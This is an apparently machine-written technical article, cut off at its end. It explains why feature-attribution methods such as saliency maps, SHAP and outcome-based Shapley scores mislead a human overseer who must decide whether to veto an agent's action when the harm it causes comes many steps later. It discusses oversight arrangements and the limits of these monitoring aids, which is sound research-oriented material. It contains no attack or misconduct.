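# Why feature attribution methods break down for sequential decision policies with delayed consequences

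## Sequential policies, feature attribution and the overseer's veto

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each input contributed to it. If a model predicts the price of a flat from its floor area, district and age, a score of +40,000 for the district means roughly that the district raised the predicted price by that much. Researchers developed most of these methods for models that make one prediction at a time, and many now apply them to policies. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent such as a game-playing program or a traffic-light controller uses to choose an action from what it observes. The agent chooses repeatedly, and each action changes what it observes next. The harm from an action may appear only many steps later, but a person with the power to stop the action has to decide before it happens. Whether attribution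 scores can help that person depends on what the scores measure for a policy.

### Policies, returns and delayed harm

The usual mathematical model of an agent acting in steps is the Markov decision process. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A state is the situation at one time step, described by features such as position or speed. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

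Suppose a self-driving delivery van has a state with four features: fuel level, distance to the next filling station, minutes behind schedule, and speed. It has a third of a tank left and is approaching the last station before a long empty stretch. Each step lasts ten minutes. Stopping to refuel brings a reward of −3 for the delay, running dry brings −100, and every other step brings 0. If the van drives on, it runs dry on the twentieth step, and nothing it does after passing the station can prevent that.

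The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Two value functions build on it. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, driving on is worth $0.95^{19} \times (-100)$, or about −37.7, and stopping is worth −3. If the policy drives on nine times out of ten in this state, $V$ is about −34.3. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also define the advantage of an action as $Q - V$, which in this state is about −3.5 for driving on and +31.3 for stopping.

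This example depends heavily on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.8$ the discounted penalty for an empty tank shrinks to −1.4, which is less than the penalty for stopping, so a policy that maximises return will drive past the station. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such policies, aims to maximise return. In practice, nobody has the true $V$ and $Q$ of a complicated policy, and the value function people use is normally a network's estimate.

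The van's rewards are all zero for nineteen steps, and an observer who saw only those steps would think driving on was the better choice. Tracing the loss on step twenty back to the decision on step one is a problem called temporal credit assignment. Supervised learning, where a model learns to predict a known answer for each input, has no direct counterpart to this problem because, as *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, it typically involves single predictions.

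### Computing an attribution score

Gradient saliency comes from image classification. A classifier computes a score $S_c(I)$ for each class $c$, "dog" for instance, from an image $I$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the easy case in which that score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w^\top I + b$. There the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel:

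$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The saliency map shades each pixel by the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to that pixel, using the largest value across colour channels if there are several. A bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot. The whole map takes only one backward pass through the network, so the method needs very little compute. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a bright pixel as one the network is "looking at", which is less precise than the mathematical definition, and adds that raw maps of this kind tend to be noisy.

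For a policy, the score of an action replaces the score of a class. Cheng and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Wang and others with extending the method to policies by differentiating the outputs of a deep reinforcement learning network with respect to a stack of input images. But the derivative describes only tiny changes. Suppose the fuel gauge has no effect on a van's policy until it falls below a tenth, at which point the van stops at the next station. With a third of a tank left, the derivative for fuel is zero, even though setting the gauge to a twentieth would change the action.

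Perturbation saliency uses a larger change of that sort: alter part of the input, run the network again, and measure how far the output moves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, did this for agents that play old video games from the screen. Their networks produce a score for each action and an estimate of $V$. To rate one spot on the current frame, they blurred a small patch around it, left all earlier frames alone, and computed

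$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u(I)$ stands for the action scores on the original frames and $\pi_u(I')$ for the scores after the blur. The same formula with $V$ in place of the action scores gives a second map, for the value estimate. They repeated the calculation at every fifth pixel and drew the results as a heat map. They chose a blur over the simpler grey square because a square adds colour and edges of its own. A grey square might even make a classifier more confident that a picture contains an elephant.

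Blurring the ball in a frame of Pong makes its position less certain, so if the agent's action scores barely change, the ball's exact position in that frame barely mattered. "Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" reports this result for an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. While the ball approached and the agent lined up its winning shot, the saliency was almost entirely on the agent's own paddle. After the shot, it moved to the ball. The paper concludes that the agent had learned a precise routine that works because the opponent is fully predictable. That conclusion is plausible, but the saliency map shows only that blurring the ball in one frame made little difference to the output.

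Shapley values come from game theory, where the problem is how to share out a result that several players produced together. A coalition is any subset of the players, and the characteristic function $v$ gives the result that each coalition achieves by itself. With $F$ as the set of all players, player $i$'s Shapley value is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big)$$

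The term in large parentheses is what $i$ adds by joining coalition $C$. The fraction in front is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ arrive before $i$. So the value is $i$'s average contribution over all joining orders.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B have 49 seats each, party C has 2, and a vote needs a simple majority, which is 51. Let $v$ be 1 if a coalition can pass a vote and 0 if it cannot. No party can pass one alone, and any two can. There are six orders of joining:

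| Order of joining | Seats after each party joins | Party that completes the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 49, 98, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 49, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 98, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 51, 100 | C |
| C, A, B | 2, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 2, 51, 100 | B |

Each party completes the majority in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as each party with 49. The formula gives the same value for C. C adds something only when it joins A alone or B alone, and each of those cases has weight $1!\,1!/3! = 1/6$.

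This scheme is appealing because Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that it alone satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the full result minus whatever the empty coalition gets. Linearity requires that if two games combine into a weighted sum, each player's shares combine with the same weights. Symmetry gives equal shares to two players who add the same amount to every coalition, as all three parties do here. Nullity gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Splitting every result equally among all players satisfies the first three, but in a parliament of 51, 47 and 2 seats it would give a third of the credit to each of the two parties whose votes never matter.

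Shapley values explain a model by treating its features as the players in a game and its output as the result. If a van's policy gives driving on a probability of 0.9 in the present state and 0.6 on average, the Shapley values of its four features add up to 0.3. The exact calculation covers every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compresses the screens of an Atari game to 16 features, which still leaves 65,536 subsets for a single decision. SHAP, the family of methods and software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, therefore approximates the values.

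### What it means to remove a feature

Shapley values require the model's output when some of its inputs are missing, but an ordinary trained network that takes four numbers needs all four to run. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues how 26 explanation methods that remove features handle this. Some set the missing feature to zero. Others use a default such as a grey pixel, a blur, or values that a second model generates. By default, the SHAP software draws the missing values from a background distribution, typically a sample of other recorded inputs, without regard to the values of the remaining features.

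Removing a feature from a finished model means replacing it with something, and the replacement also carries information. Setting the van's fuel reading to zero, for example, indicates an empty tank rather than an unknown fuel level.

A few methods in the catalogue avoid the substitution by training a separate model for every subset of features. Beechey and colleagues considered the equivalent for agents, training a new policy on each subset, and decided against it. Training may never settle on a policy when features are missing. Even if it does, the new policy solves a different problem and need not behave as the original agent would with less information.

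### Why people run these tools on policies

These calculations don't require the model to be a classifier. The software works with any function that takes numbers as input and returns a number, so the same code runs unchanged on a policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the substitution, with the state as the input, the policy as the model and the action as the output.

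In his review of more than 250 papers up to 2024, Saulières counts 32 that explain single actions with saliency maps and 13 that do so with SHAP, including work on traffic lights and on emergency control of power systems. To cover a whole episode (one run of the agent from start to finish), researchers compute SHAP values for each state and plot them over time. Each point on the plot comes from a separate calculation about one state, even though the plot looks like an account of the whole episode.

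Qian and colleagues found an unusual example of this when they trained agents with three different algorithms to play Ms. Pac-Man and computed SHAP values over the states each agent visited. One agent took the same action throughout, and its SHAP values were close to zero for every feature. These values are correct in that the output never varied, so there was no variation to divide among the features, but they don't reflect what happened in the game.

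### Overseers, vetoes and fallback actions

An overseer is a person or system with the authority to veto an agent's proposed action, which means blocking it before it takes effect. The fallback action is what happens instead, such as waiting or handing control to a person. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat vetoing as the real-time part of human oversight, in which someone monitors a system and can halt or override a single output before harm occurs. They add that the overseer needs the understanding to recognise when to act and the control to do it.

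Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, built a simple version of the arrangement. At each step of a video game, a human saw the current state $s$ and the agent's proposed action $a$. If the action was catastrophic, the human replaced it with a safe action $a^*$. After four and a half hours, a classifier trained to imitate the human's decisions took over as overseer. The agents then caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

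Those results cover only what the experimenters call "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which an overseer can avert just before they happen without any skill at the game. They contrast these with losing a point in Pong, where the critical error often came hundreds of frames earlier. The van's empty tank is like the lost point, because a veto can't help once the trouble is obvious.

Overseers of this kind are now common outside games. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents built on language models, describes a widespread pattern in which the agent pauses before each potentially consequential action until a person confirms it. That person is often the user, which, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, makes user and overseer harder to tell apart. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that human approval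 of every action becomes impossible as chains of actions grow longer, and recommends human decisions at set points, matched to how risky and how reversible an action is.

An overseer at such a point might well have a saliency map or a list of SHAP values on the screen. Such scores can fail in four ways when applied to a policy. They can explain the wrong quantity, miss causes at other time steps, or depend on the policy's outputs for states that cannot occur, and two methods can give conflicting scores for the same decision. As the van nears the last filling station, the practical question is what an overseer would need to know to decide well whether to block "drive on".

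## Three different things to explain: the action, the result and the forecast

Suppose the van's overseer sees a score of −0.5 for the fuel level. The overseer can't interpret it without knowing whether the software was explaining the probability that the van drives on, the return the van will go on to collect, or a network's estimate of that return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) showed that one feature can get quite different scores for these in the same state. In a 2025 extension, Beechey and colleagues named the three targets behaviour, outcomes and predictions, and criticised earlier work for conflating them. Applying SHAP to a policy explains behaviour, and applying it to a value function explains predictions, but neither explains the outcome, which is usually what an overseer cares about.

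### One road sign, three scores

A self-driving car navigates by road signs that each show a direction and a distance. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles. The sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. The car follows both signs. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10, with no discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have given the same return, because a route of equal length starts there. Turning right at the second junction would have taken the car off the map and ended the trip with a return of −1.

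The two features are the sign's direction and its distance. To work out what the car does when it can't see one of them, Beechey and colleagues average the policy's behaviour over all the states it visits that match whatever is still visible. If the car sees neither feature, it could be at either junction, so it turns right half the time. Either feature alone is enough to tell the junctions apart, so direction and distance always share the credit equally:

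| Junction | Quantity explained | Neither feature visible | One or both visible | Score of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| First | Return | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Second | Return | 4 | 9 | +2.5 |
| Second | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | +0.25 |

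At the first junction, the sign's direction has a positive behaviour score, a zero score for the result and a negative score for the forecast, and all three are correct. The arrow made the car turn right but didn't change the length of the trip. An onlooker who sees a right-pointing arrow learns that the car is still at the far junction, which lowers the forecast from 8.5 to 8. The behaviour score is +0.25 at both junctions, so an overseer who took it to mean that the arrow was important for getting there would be wrong at the first junction and right at the second.

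### The action: SHAP on a policy

For behaviour, the characteristic function is the average probability of the chosen action $a$ over states that match the present one on the visible features:

$$v_{\text{beh}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big]$$

Here $S$ is a state drawn from those the policy visits, and $S_C = s_C$ means that it agrees with the present state $s$ on every feature in $C$. (SHAP's default background distribution ignores that condition.)

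It is easy to choose the wrong quantity to explain, even when explaining only the action. Some researchers ran SHAP on the number assigned to the policy's chosen action rather than on a probability. That makes sense for a steering angle but not for a choice among separate actions. If north is coded as 0, east as 1 and south as 2, the average of north and south is east. Explaining the probability of one action at a time avoids this problem.

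The SHAP values that Qian and colleagues computed for their game-playing agents are behaviour scores too, and the team measured return separately. Such scores can show what the policy responds to, which helps with debugging, but they don't show whether responding that way was a good idea.

### The forecast: SHAP on a value function

Since a value function estimates return, SHAP on a value function looks like the obvious remedy. The characteristic function has the same form as before, with the value estimate $\hat V$ in place of the action probability:

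$$v_{\text{pred}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(S) \,\big|\, S_C = s_C\big]$$

Beechey and colleagues tested this idea on a tiny grid called Gridworld-A. The grid is two squares wide and three high, and the two top squares are goals. The agent starts in one of the bottom squares (states 1 and 2) with equal probability, and the middle squares are states 3 and 4. Each move gives a reward of -1 and reaching a goal adds 10, with no discounting. The best action is north in every state. Moving north leads to a total reward of 8 from the bottom row, which is two moves from a goal, and 9 from the middle row.

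The scores below are for $Q(s, \text{north})$ in state 1, where $x = 1$ and $y = 1$:

| Visible features | States that match | Average Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | (8 + 8 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 8.5 |
| $x = 1$ | 1, 3 | (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5 |
| $y = 1$ | 1, 2 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 |
| Both | 1 | 8 |

Adding $y$ moves the average from 8.5 to 8 whether it joins before or after $x$, so the Shapley value of $y$ is −0.5 and that of $x$ is 0. In the middle row, the same arithmetic gives $y$ a value of +0.5.

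If the agent itself can't see the $y$ coordinate, it still goes north, because it goes north everywhere, and it still collects 8. Seeing $y$ therefore changes neither the action nor the return. The −0.5 is a change in the forecast. Someone who learns that the agent is in the bottom row should expect half a point less than someone who knows nothing.

Explaining the forecast can also miss features that determine the action. In tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, an agent can at best draw. With −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the value function of an optimal agent is 0 in every state it reaches. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line, and the agent must take the bottom-centre square or lose. Those two marks are the most important features on the board, but SHAP on the value function gives all nine squares a score of zero because the forecast is a draw whichever squares are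 visible.

Both results occur because hiding a feature from the value function doesn't hide it from the agent. The forecast is still for an agent that sees everything, so the calculation never includes the mistake the agent would make without the feature.

One of the two examples has a constant policy and the other a constant value function, and Beechey and colleagues concede that such cases are uncommon. But they also found persistent differences between prediction scores and outcome scores when they compared them in every state of a randomly built grid of 80 states. The scores also differ in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind in their 2025 paper, where neither the policy nor the value function is constant. The secret code is two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA, and a clue reveals that one letter is in the right place. The clue is valuable and gets a positive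 score for behaviour and for outcome, but its prediction score is strongly negative, because two codes remain possible, whereas a clue of zero would have left only one.

In 2023 the same researchers wrote that SHAP on a value function has no relation to performance or behaviour. Two years later they viewed it more favourably and treated predictions as a separate target. One of their new examples suggests why. A player rolls two dice and may re-roll either or both each turn, the game ends with probability 0.5 after every turn, and a total of 10 or more wins. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. When the dice show a 3 and a 6, the 3 has a prediction score of −0.22 and the 6 has +0.23. Across all the states of the game, a die has a negative score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. So prediction scores can sometimes identify what is wrong with a situation.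 But this is only one simple game, and in Gridworld-A the same kind of score counts against a coordinate that has nothing wrong with it.

### The result: hiding features from the agent

To learn how much a feature contributes to the return, one has to hide it from the agent and see how the agent then fares. Beechey and colleagues call their general approach SVERL, for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning, and it includes two characteristic functions for performance. Write $\pi_C$ for the policy that acts on the features in $C$ alone, choosing each action with the averaged probability $v_{\text{beh}}(C)$. The local version uses $\pi_C$ only in the state under explanation:

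$$v_{\text{local}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big], \qquad \hat\pi(a \mid s_t) = \begin{cases} \pi_C(a \mid s_t) & \text{if } s_t = s \\ \pi(a \mid s_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The global version hides the features in every state:

$$v_{\text{global}}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_C}\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big]$$

Computing this means choosing a subset of features, running the policy from $s$ many times with only those features visible, averaging the returns, and repeating the process for all the other subsets. The Shapley formula then divides the difference in average return between seeing every feature and seeing none among the features. In Gridworld-A, the agent always goes north even when features are hidden, so the average return is 8 for every subset and both coordinates score zero. In the tic-tac-toe position, the opponent's two marks get the highest scores on the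 board.

Beechey and colleagues print the intermediate returns for a slightly less trivial grid, where the best action is east in state 1 and north in all the others. With full sight, the return from state 1 is 6. An agent that sees neither coordinate there goes north six times out of seven, which gets it nowhere, and the wasted moves bring its average return down to 0. Seeing only $x$ restores the full 6, and seeing only $y$ gives 4. The outcome scores are

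$$\phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(6-0)+(6-4)\big] = 4, \qquad \phi_y = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(4-0)+(6-6)\big] = 2$$

In neighboring state 2, $y$ scores about −0.17. An agent that sees only its row there is more likely to mistake the state for state 1 and go east.

The global scores are averages over all the states the agent visits. For Gridworld-B, which has the same pattern of best actions, they are 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$, so an agent that sees both coordinates collects about 2.07 more on average than one that sees neither. Behaviour and prediction scores can't be summarised this way. Beechey and colleagues prove that averaging them over the states the policy visits gives exactly zero for every feature, because these scores measure departures from that same average.

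How do outcome scores relate to the behaviour scores that SHAP produces? When the agent never comes back to state $s$, the link is simple. The local return is then $\sum_a \pi_C(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$, and because Shapley values are linear,

$$\phi_i^{\text{out}} = \sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)\, \phi_i^{\text{beh}}(a)$$

A feature's outcome score is the sum of its behaviour scores for all the actions, each multiplied by that action's Q-value. The road sign scores zero at the first junction because it shifts probability between two turns with the same Q-value. The van's four features together raise the probability of driving on from 0.6 to 0.9 and lower the probability of stopping by the same amount. Driving on has a Q-value of −37.7 and stopping has a Q-value of −3, so the features' outcome scores add up to $0.3 \times (-37.7) - 0.3 \times (-3)$, or about −10.4 points of return. A SHAP plot of the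 policy would show only the 0.3 change in probability, not the loss of return.

The formula also shows why explaining the best action isn't enough. In one state of another small grid, Beechey and colleagues found that the $x$ coordinate raised the probability of the best action more than $y$ did, yet the two had equal outcome scores because $x$ also raised the probability of the worst action.

### When a negative score needs a story

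Outcome scores still need interpretation, and the Taxi task shows how badly they can be misread. A taxi drives around a grid, collects a passenger and delivers them. Its state has four features: the taxi's $x$ and $y$ coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Each action gives a reward of −1, a correct delivery gives 20, and trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place gives −10. In a state where the taxi had not yet collected its passenger, Beechey and colleagues found a negative outcome score for the destination. They attribute this to the fact that a taxi given the destination but not the passenger's location tends to set off for the destination too early.

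That account of the arithmetic is sensible, but the real taxi always sees both and its policy is optimal, so it never makes this mistake. The negative score comes entirely from hypothetical taxis with part of their view missing, so it doesn't mean that the real taxi would do better if it ignored the destination.

The 2023 paper also reported that $y$ contributed much more than $x$ in that state, and gave the persuasive reason that a taxi that can't see its $y$ coordinate may attempt a pick-up on the wrong square and lose 10 points. Two years later, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates, so the larger score belonged to $x$. They maintain that the original discussion was not entirely wrong, but considered only some subsets of features. They had invented the method and the task had only four features, yet they still gave a convincing explanation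 for a reversed result, and an overseer with a few seconds to decide is unlikely to do better.

They were more careful with Minesweeper. In one position, unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome scores. The natural guess was that noticing an unopened square makes the agent more likely to click on it. To check, they computed a second set of scores for the probability of opening each square, and these fitted the guess. That seems the right procedure, but it means that interpreting the outcome scores requires a second analysis.

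### What outcome scores cost

Exact calculation requires averaging over the state space for each subset of features, so the computation grows as $2^n \times |\mathcal{S}|$ for $n$ features and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states. Outcome scores take the most computation, because each pair of a state and a subset defines a different policy, whose return has to be estimated separately. Minesweeper on a four-by-four board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, is close to the limit of what Beechey and colleagues could calculate exactly.

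*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* introduces a cheaper method called FastSVERL, which replaces most of this work with three neural networks:

1. The behaviour network receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Many states look alike once masked, and the squared-error training pushes the network towards their average, which is $\pi_C$.
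2. The return network takes the current state, the state under explanation and the subset of visible features, and estimates the return for that combination. One network thus stands in for $2^n \times |\mathcal{S}|$ separate estimates.
3. The Shapley network outputs the scores of all features at once. Its training rewards scores that add up, for any subset, to roughly what that subset contributes. A final correction spreads any remainder equally, so that the scores sum to the right total.

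In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact answers are available, all three networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01, although errors built up from one network to the next. In a separate test on grids of different sizes, behaviour scores needed more training as the number of states grew, but the number of features made little difference. Training still converged after roughly a million updates on the largest Mastermind game, which had 36 features and at least 280 billion states.

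Nobody can compute the exact scores for a game of that size, so a stable training curve is the only evidence that the scores are right. The return network also has no proof of convergence, unlike the other two. All three learn from states that the agent has visited, so their scores are presumably least reliable in rare situations, which an overseer would most want explained.

### Does ordinary SHAP track return anyway?

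There is decent evidence that behaviour scores are often a good stand-in for outcome scores, and where they are, the extra work of computing outcome scores is hard to justify. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) tested this on six simulated control tasks. One was landing a spacecraft on the moon, and the other five were moving robots of different shapes forward as fast as possible. The tests used well-trained agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque on each joint.

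For each agent, they computed SHAP values in 1,000 states drawn from ten episodes. They averaged the absolute values for each feature, divided by how much each action normally varies, and averaged again over the actions to get one importance score per feature. Then they fixed one feature at a time at its average, ran the agent for 100 episodes, and recorded the return. If SHAP importance tracks performance, the return should be lowest when the most important features are fixed, giving a strongly negative correlation between importance and return.

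| Task | Input features | Correlation | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.909 | 83% |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.829 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | −0.557 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.036 | 0.1% |

Engelhardt and colleagues conclude that SHAP is a valuable tool for such agents, and the results for Swimmer and the lunar lander support this conclusion. Anyone choosing which of a swimmer's sensors to protect could reasonably follow the SHAP ranking. In the three tasks in the middle of the table, the trend holds only loosely, and many features with low SHAP importance mattered more than features ranked above them.

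Hopper, a one-legged robot, breaks this pattern. Its return is normally about 3,660, and losing any one of its 11 features ruined that return to nearly the same degree, whatever the feature's SHAP value. But when new Hopper agents were trained without one of the features from the start, most reached a return of around 3,000 or more. So the original policy depended on most of these features only because it had never learned to hop without them.

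Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of the cases where a supposedly unimportant feature turned out to be crucial. In each one, the robot fell over or reached a position that ended the episode. They suggest that SHAP importance fails more often in fragile environments, where a small change in an action can cause a sudden and irreversible failure. They offer this as speculation, and the results fit it only partly, since Walker2d can also fall over yet has the third-strongest correlation. If they are right, this is a problem for oversight, because a veto is meant to prevent this kind of failure.

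An average return can also hide the effect of losing a feature. Without the angle of its front tip, Swimmer had either very good episodes or very bad ones. It could still sense how fast the tip was turning, but that speed is zero at either end of the swing, so the agent had to guess which side the tip was on. The robot came to a standstill when the guess was wrong. Agents that could cope with losing any single feature often failed when several were hidden together.

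The study doesn't show that SHAP values for a single decision indicate how much that decision will reduce the return. Its importance figures are averages over 1,000 states, and its returns come from whole episodes with a feature missing throughout, whereas an overseer has one state and one proposed action. Engelhardt and colleagues mention running SHAP directly on the episode's return, which would be close to the global outcome scores above, but they left this for later because of the computation required.

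### What outcome scores leave out

The van's overseer can learn even from exact outcome scores only which features mattered to the return, not what will happen. The overseer can't tell from a score of −7 for the fuel level that the tank will run dry, that this will happen on the twentieth step, or that nothing after the filling station can prevent it.

The scores are also based on the wrong comparison for a veto. The overseer has to choose between letting the van drive on, worth −37.7, and stopping it, worth −3, but the list doesn't include that difference of 34.7. The scores' total of −10.4 is the difference between the van as it is and a van that can't see its own state and drives on six times out of ten.

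Scores of zero are even harder to interpret. At the first junction in the road sign example, every outcome score is zero because both roads are fine, but the scores would also be zero if both roads led to a collapsed bridge. Now consider a van with a cruder policy that drives on in every state, whatever its gauges show. Hiding the fuel level changes nothing, so the behaviour and outcome scores are both zero for fuel, as they are for every other feature. An overseer who already knows that fuel should matter here might find that zero alarming, but the display would look the same as the one for Gridworld-A, where the agent ignores its coordinates because north is always right.

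Obtaining the missing information would take little extra computation, because estimating outcome scores for the original van already involves running it forward many times from the filling station. In some runs it stops, and in others it drives on and ends with an empty tank. The method averages these runs into a return before the overseer sees anything.

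## Which steps caused a delayed outcome

Feature attribution divides one network output among the inputs at a single step, while temporal credit assignment divides an outcome, such as the van's empty tank on step twenty, among the steps that led to it. In 1961 Marvin Minsky described the task as distributing "credit for success of a complex strategy among the many decisions" behind it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) quotes this and adds that the credit should be causal, meaning that an action's share should reflect its effect on the return. Beechey and colleagues' outcome scores also explain a return, but they divide it among the features of a state.

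### Adding up scores from separate steps

Running SHAP on all twenty steps and then adding up or plotting the results doesn't identify the step at fault. Each step's total is the gap between the chosen action's probability and its average probability. At the filling station, that gap was 0.3. Suppose the van slows down for a bend on step twelve, which the policy does with probability 1 in that state and 0.1 on average. The total there is 0.9, three times as large, although slowing down has nothing to do with the empty tank. The calculation also doesn't use rewards, so if the penalty for running dry were 1,000 points instead of 100 and the policy stayed the same, every score would stay the same too.

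SHAP on a value function involves rewards, but the plot is no better. Once the van has passed the station, the forecast is −39.7 on step two. It then falls steadily to −100 on step twenty, because the penalty is discounted less as it gets closer. Each step's scores add up to the difference between the forecast and its average, so the most negative total comes on step twenty, when the van's actions can no longer change the outcome.

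### Replaying an episode with different actions

Li and colleagues use Shapley values too, but their players are the actions in one recorded episode. To find out what an action contributed, they replay the episode with a different action in its place. The replacement comes from a baseline policy, which represents what the agent might have done instead. If $C$ is the set of steps whose actions the replay replaces, the characteristic function is

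$$v(C) = G - G_C$$

where $G$ is the recorded return and $G_C$ is the return of the replay. The replay works as follows:

1. It starts from the first recorded state.
2. At a step in $C$, it draws an action from the baseline policy.
3. At any other step, it repeats the recorded action if it is still in the recorded state. If the state has changed, the agent's own policy chooses a new action.
4. If the state and the action both match the record, it copies the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise the simulator draws new ones.

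Copying the recorded events keeps luck out of the comparison. If the van met a headwind in the recorded run, it should meet the same headwind in the replay. Otherwise, the weather might account for a difference in fuel use. Once the replay leaves the recorded path, the simulator has no events to copy and has to draw new chance events. A replay can also return to the recorded path. In a five-step example, Li and colleagues replace the actions at steps two, four and five. The replay diverges after step two, happens to reach the recorded state again at step four, and then diverges again.

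The Shapley formula then turns these differences into a credit for each action. The credits add up to the recorded return minus the return of a replay with every action replaced. A positive credit means the action did better than the baseline would have. Twenty steps have more than a million subsets, so in practice the method samples subsets and uses each replay to update the estimates for all the steps.

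### Skill and luck

Li and colleagues compare methods of assigning credit using a small example with two roads. An agent that acts at random picks a road with its first action, takes many steps that have no effect, and then makes a final choice between two options. On the skill road, one option gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. On the luck road, a coin toss determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, whatever the agent chooses.

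Discounting gives an action more credit the closer it is to the reward. With 100 actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and a final reward of 1, the last action gets 1 and the first gets 0.37. The 98 actions in between had no effect, yet each gets more credit than the first. The credits are also the same on both roads, so the last choice gets full credit for winning a coin toss.

Advantages do better. A random agent's expected return is 0.5 on either road, so the first action has an advantage of 0 whichever road it takes. The last action has an advantage of 0.5 if it is the winning choice on the skill road, and 0 on the luck road, which is correct. Li and colleagues object that the first action should get more credit on the skill road, because it led to a place where the last choice could make a difference. Whether the advantage is wrong depends on what it is meant to measure. The two roads are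 equally good for an agent that will go on to choose at random, but in an episode that ended with the winning choice, taking the skill road was part of how the agent won.

The counterfactual credits for that winning episode follow from four replays, with the agent's own random policy as the baseline:

| Actions replaced | Average return of the replay | Difference from the recorded return of 1 |
|---|---|---|
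| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| First only | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the replay replaces only the first action, half the runs take the skill road again and repeat the recorded win, and the other half end in a coin toss. The credits are

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.25-0)+(0.5-0.5)\big] = 0.125, \qquad \phi_{\text{last}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.5-0)+(0.5-0.25)\big] = 0.375$$

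On the luck road, both credits are 0 on average, so the method makes the distinction that Li and colleagues wanted. For a single episode it is less reliable. Under the replay rule, changing the last action also means tossing the coin again, if the toss comes after that action. The same calculation for one lucky win then gives the first and last actions about 0.19 each, which is more than the first action earned on the skill road. After a lost toss, each gets −0.19. The luck averages out over many episodes, which is enough for training an agent, but someone investigating one accident has only one episode. (In the version that Li and colleagues use for training, the toss comes near the start, and the last action's credit is exactly zero.)

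The training results suggest that the credits are useful for learning. When noise was added to every reward, an agent trained on the credits succeeded more often than agents trained with ten other methods. Without the noise, several of those methods did as well or better.

### Credit depends on the baseline

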